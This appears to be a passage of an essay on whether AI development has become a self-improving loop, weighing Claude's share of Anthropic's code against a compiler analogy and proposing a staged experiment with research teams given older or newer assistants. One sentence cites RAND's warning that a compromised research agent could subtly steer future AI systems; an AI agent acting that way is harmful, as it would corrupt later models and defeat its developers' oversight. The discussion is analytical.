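Software has arguably started to improve software, with a great deal of human help. Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic uses to develop its next models. OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Astra was its first model for which other models had a significant role in supervising the training, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). RAND warns that someone who compromised a research agent inside a laboratory could subtly influence the development of future AI systems. That could happen only if current models already contributed to the development of later ones.

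Unlike Engelbart's mouse, a better Claude can find a bug or suggest an experiment that an earlier Claude would have missed, so the model produced in one round does some of the thinking in the next. If we treat the line of models as the system being improved, an improvement can at least partly reach the mind that produces further improvements. Yudkowsky gave this as his reason for calling AI, but not civilisation, recursive.

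The other reading is that civilisation's old loop has gained a new tool. One Anthropic employee says that "humans have ideas", which the models then implement, test and evaluate about ten times faster than before. Compilers are a much older example of software used this way. They write nearly all the instructions that computers run, so measured by code written, programming was almost completely automated decades ago. Compilers made programmers far more productive, but programmers still decided what to write, so people did not regard compilers as designing their own successors.

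The comparison with compilers shows that a high share of code written by Claude proves very little. The comparison is weaker for Claude's other tasks, because no compiler has ever proposed a hypothesis or suggested an experiment. The second reading is most convincing about what the loop depends on, such as chips, money and human decisions, while the first is most convincing about what is new in the loop.

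### A measurement that would separate the readings

Sarma and colleagues list several things the industry doesn't systematically report, including the share of research that is automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, and how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas. The third would be the most informative because it concerns results rather than activity.

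An AI's contribution would also be difficult to measure fairly. Suppose that Claude suggests 1,000 changes to a training method, a researcher picks one, and it makes the next model 5% cheaper to train. Claude had the idea, but without the researcher, Anthropic might have tried the wrong ones. There may be no correct way to divide the credit, for the same reason that nobody can say what percentage of human ability comes from brains rather than culture.

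An experiment could avoid dividing the credit by changing one input at a time:

1. Assign research teams at random to work with either an older model or a newer one. Give all the teams the same number of people and the same computing power.
2. After six months, use each group's methods to train a new model on the same budget.
3. Give the two new models to fresh teams, which all start from the same code, and compare their progress over the next six months.

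If the teams with the newer assistant produce a better model in the second step, AI is a useful research tool, as both readings predict. The third step tests whether the better model is also better at helping with research. Since all the fresh teams start from the same code, any difference between them has to come from the assistants. If there is no difference, the first gain was like the $10,000 bond, which raised the owner's income once. If the teams with the better model make more progress, an improvement has fed back through the software. That would be a loop, though it might still be too weak to sustain itself, as Naam's estimate suggests.

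Training the largest models twice for an experiment would be extremely expensive. Smaller models would be cheaper, but the result might not carry over to large ones, as happened with the work of Anthropic's agents on supervision. The experiment would also need large teams, or many of them, so that a few exceptional researchers didn't decide the outcome.

Every team would still include people, so someone who favoured the second reading could reply that the loop ran through them. A laboratory could test this by repeating the experiment with people making fewer of the decisions. Some teams might choose every research direction themselves, others might only approve directions that the model proposed, and others might leave the choice entirely to the model. If progress almost stopped without human choices, the software would be a powerful tool in a loop that people were running. If progress hardly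 changed, people would be contributing little to the loop, although it would still need a supply of chips.
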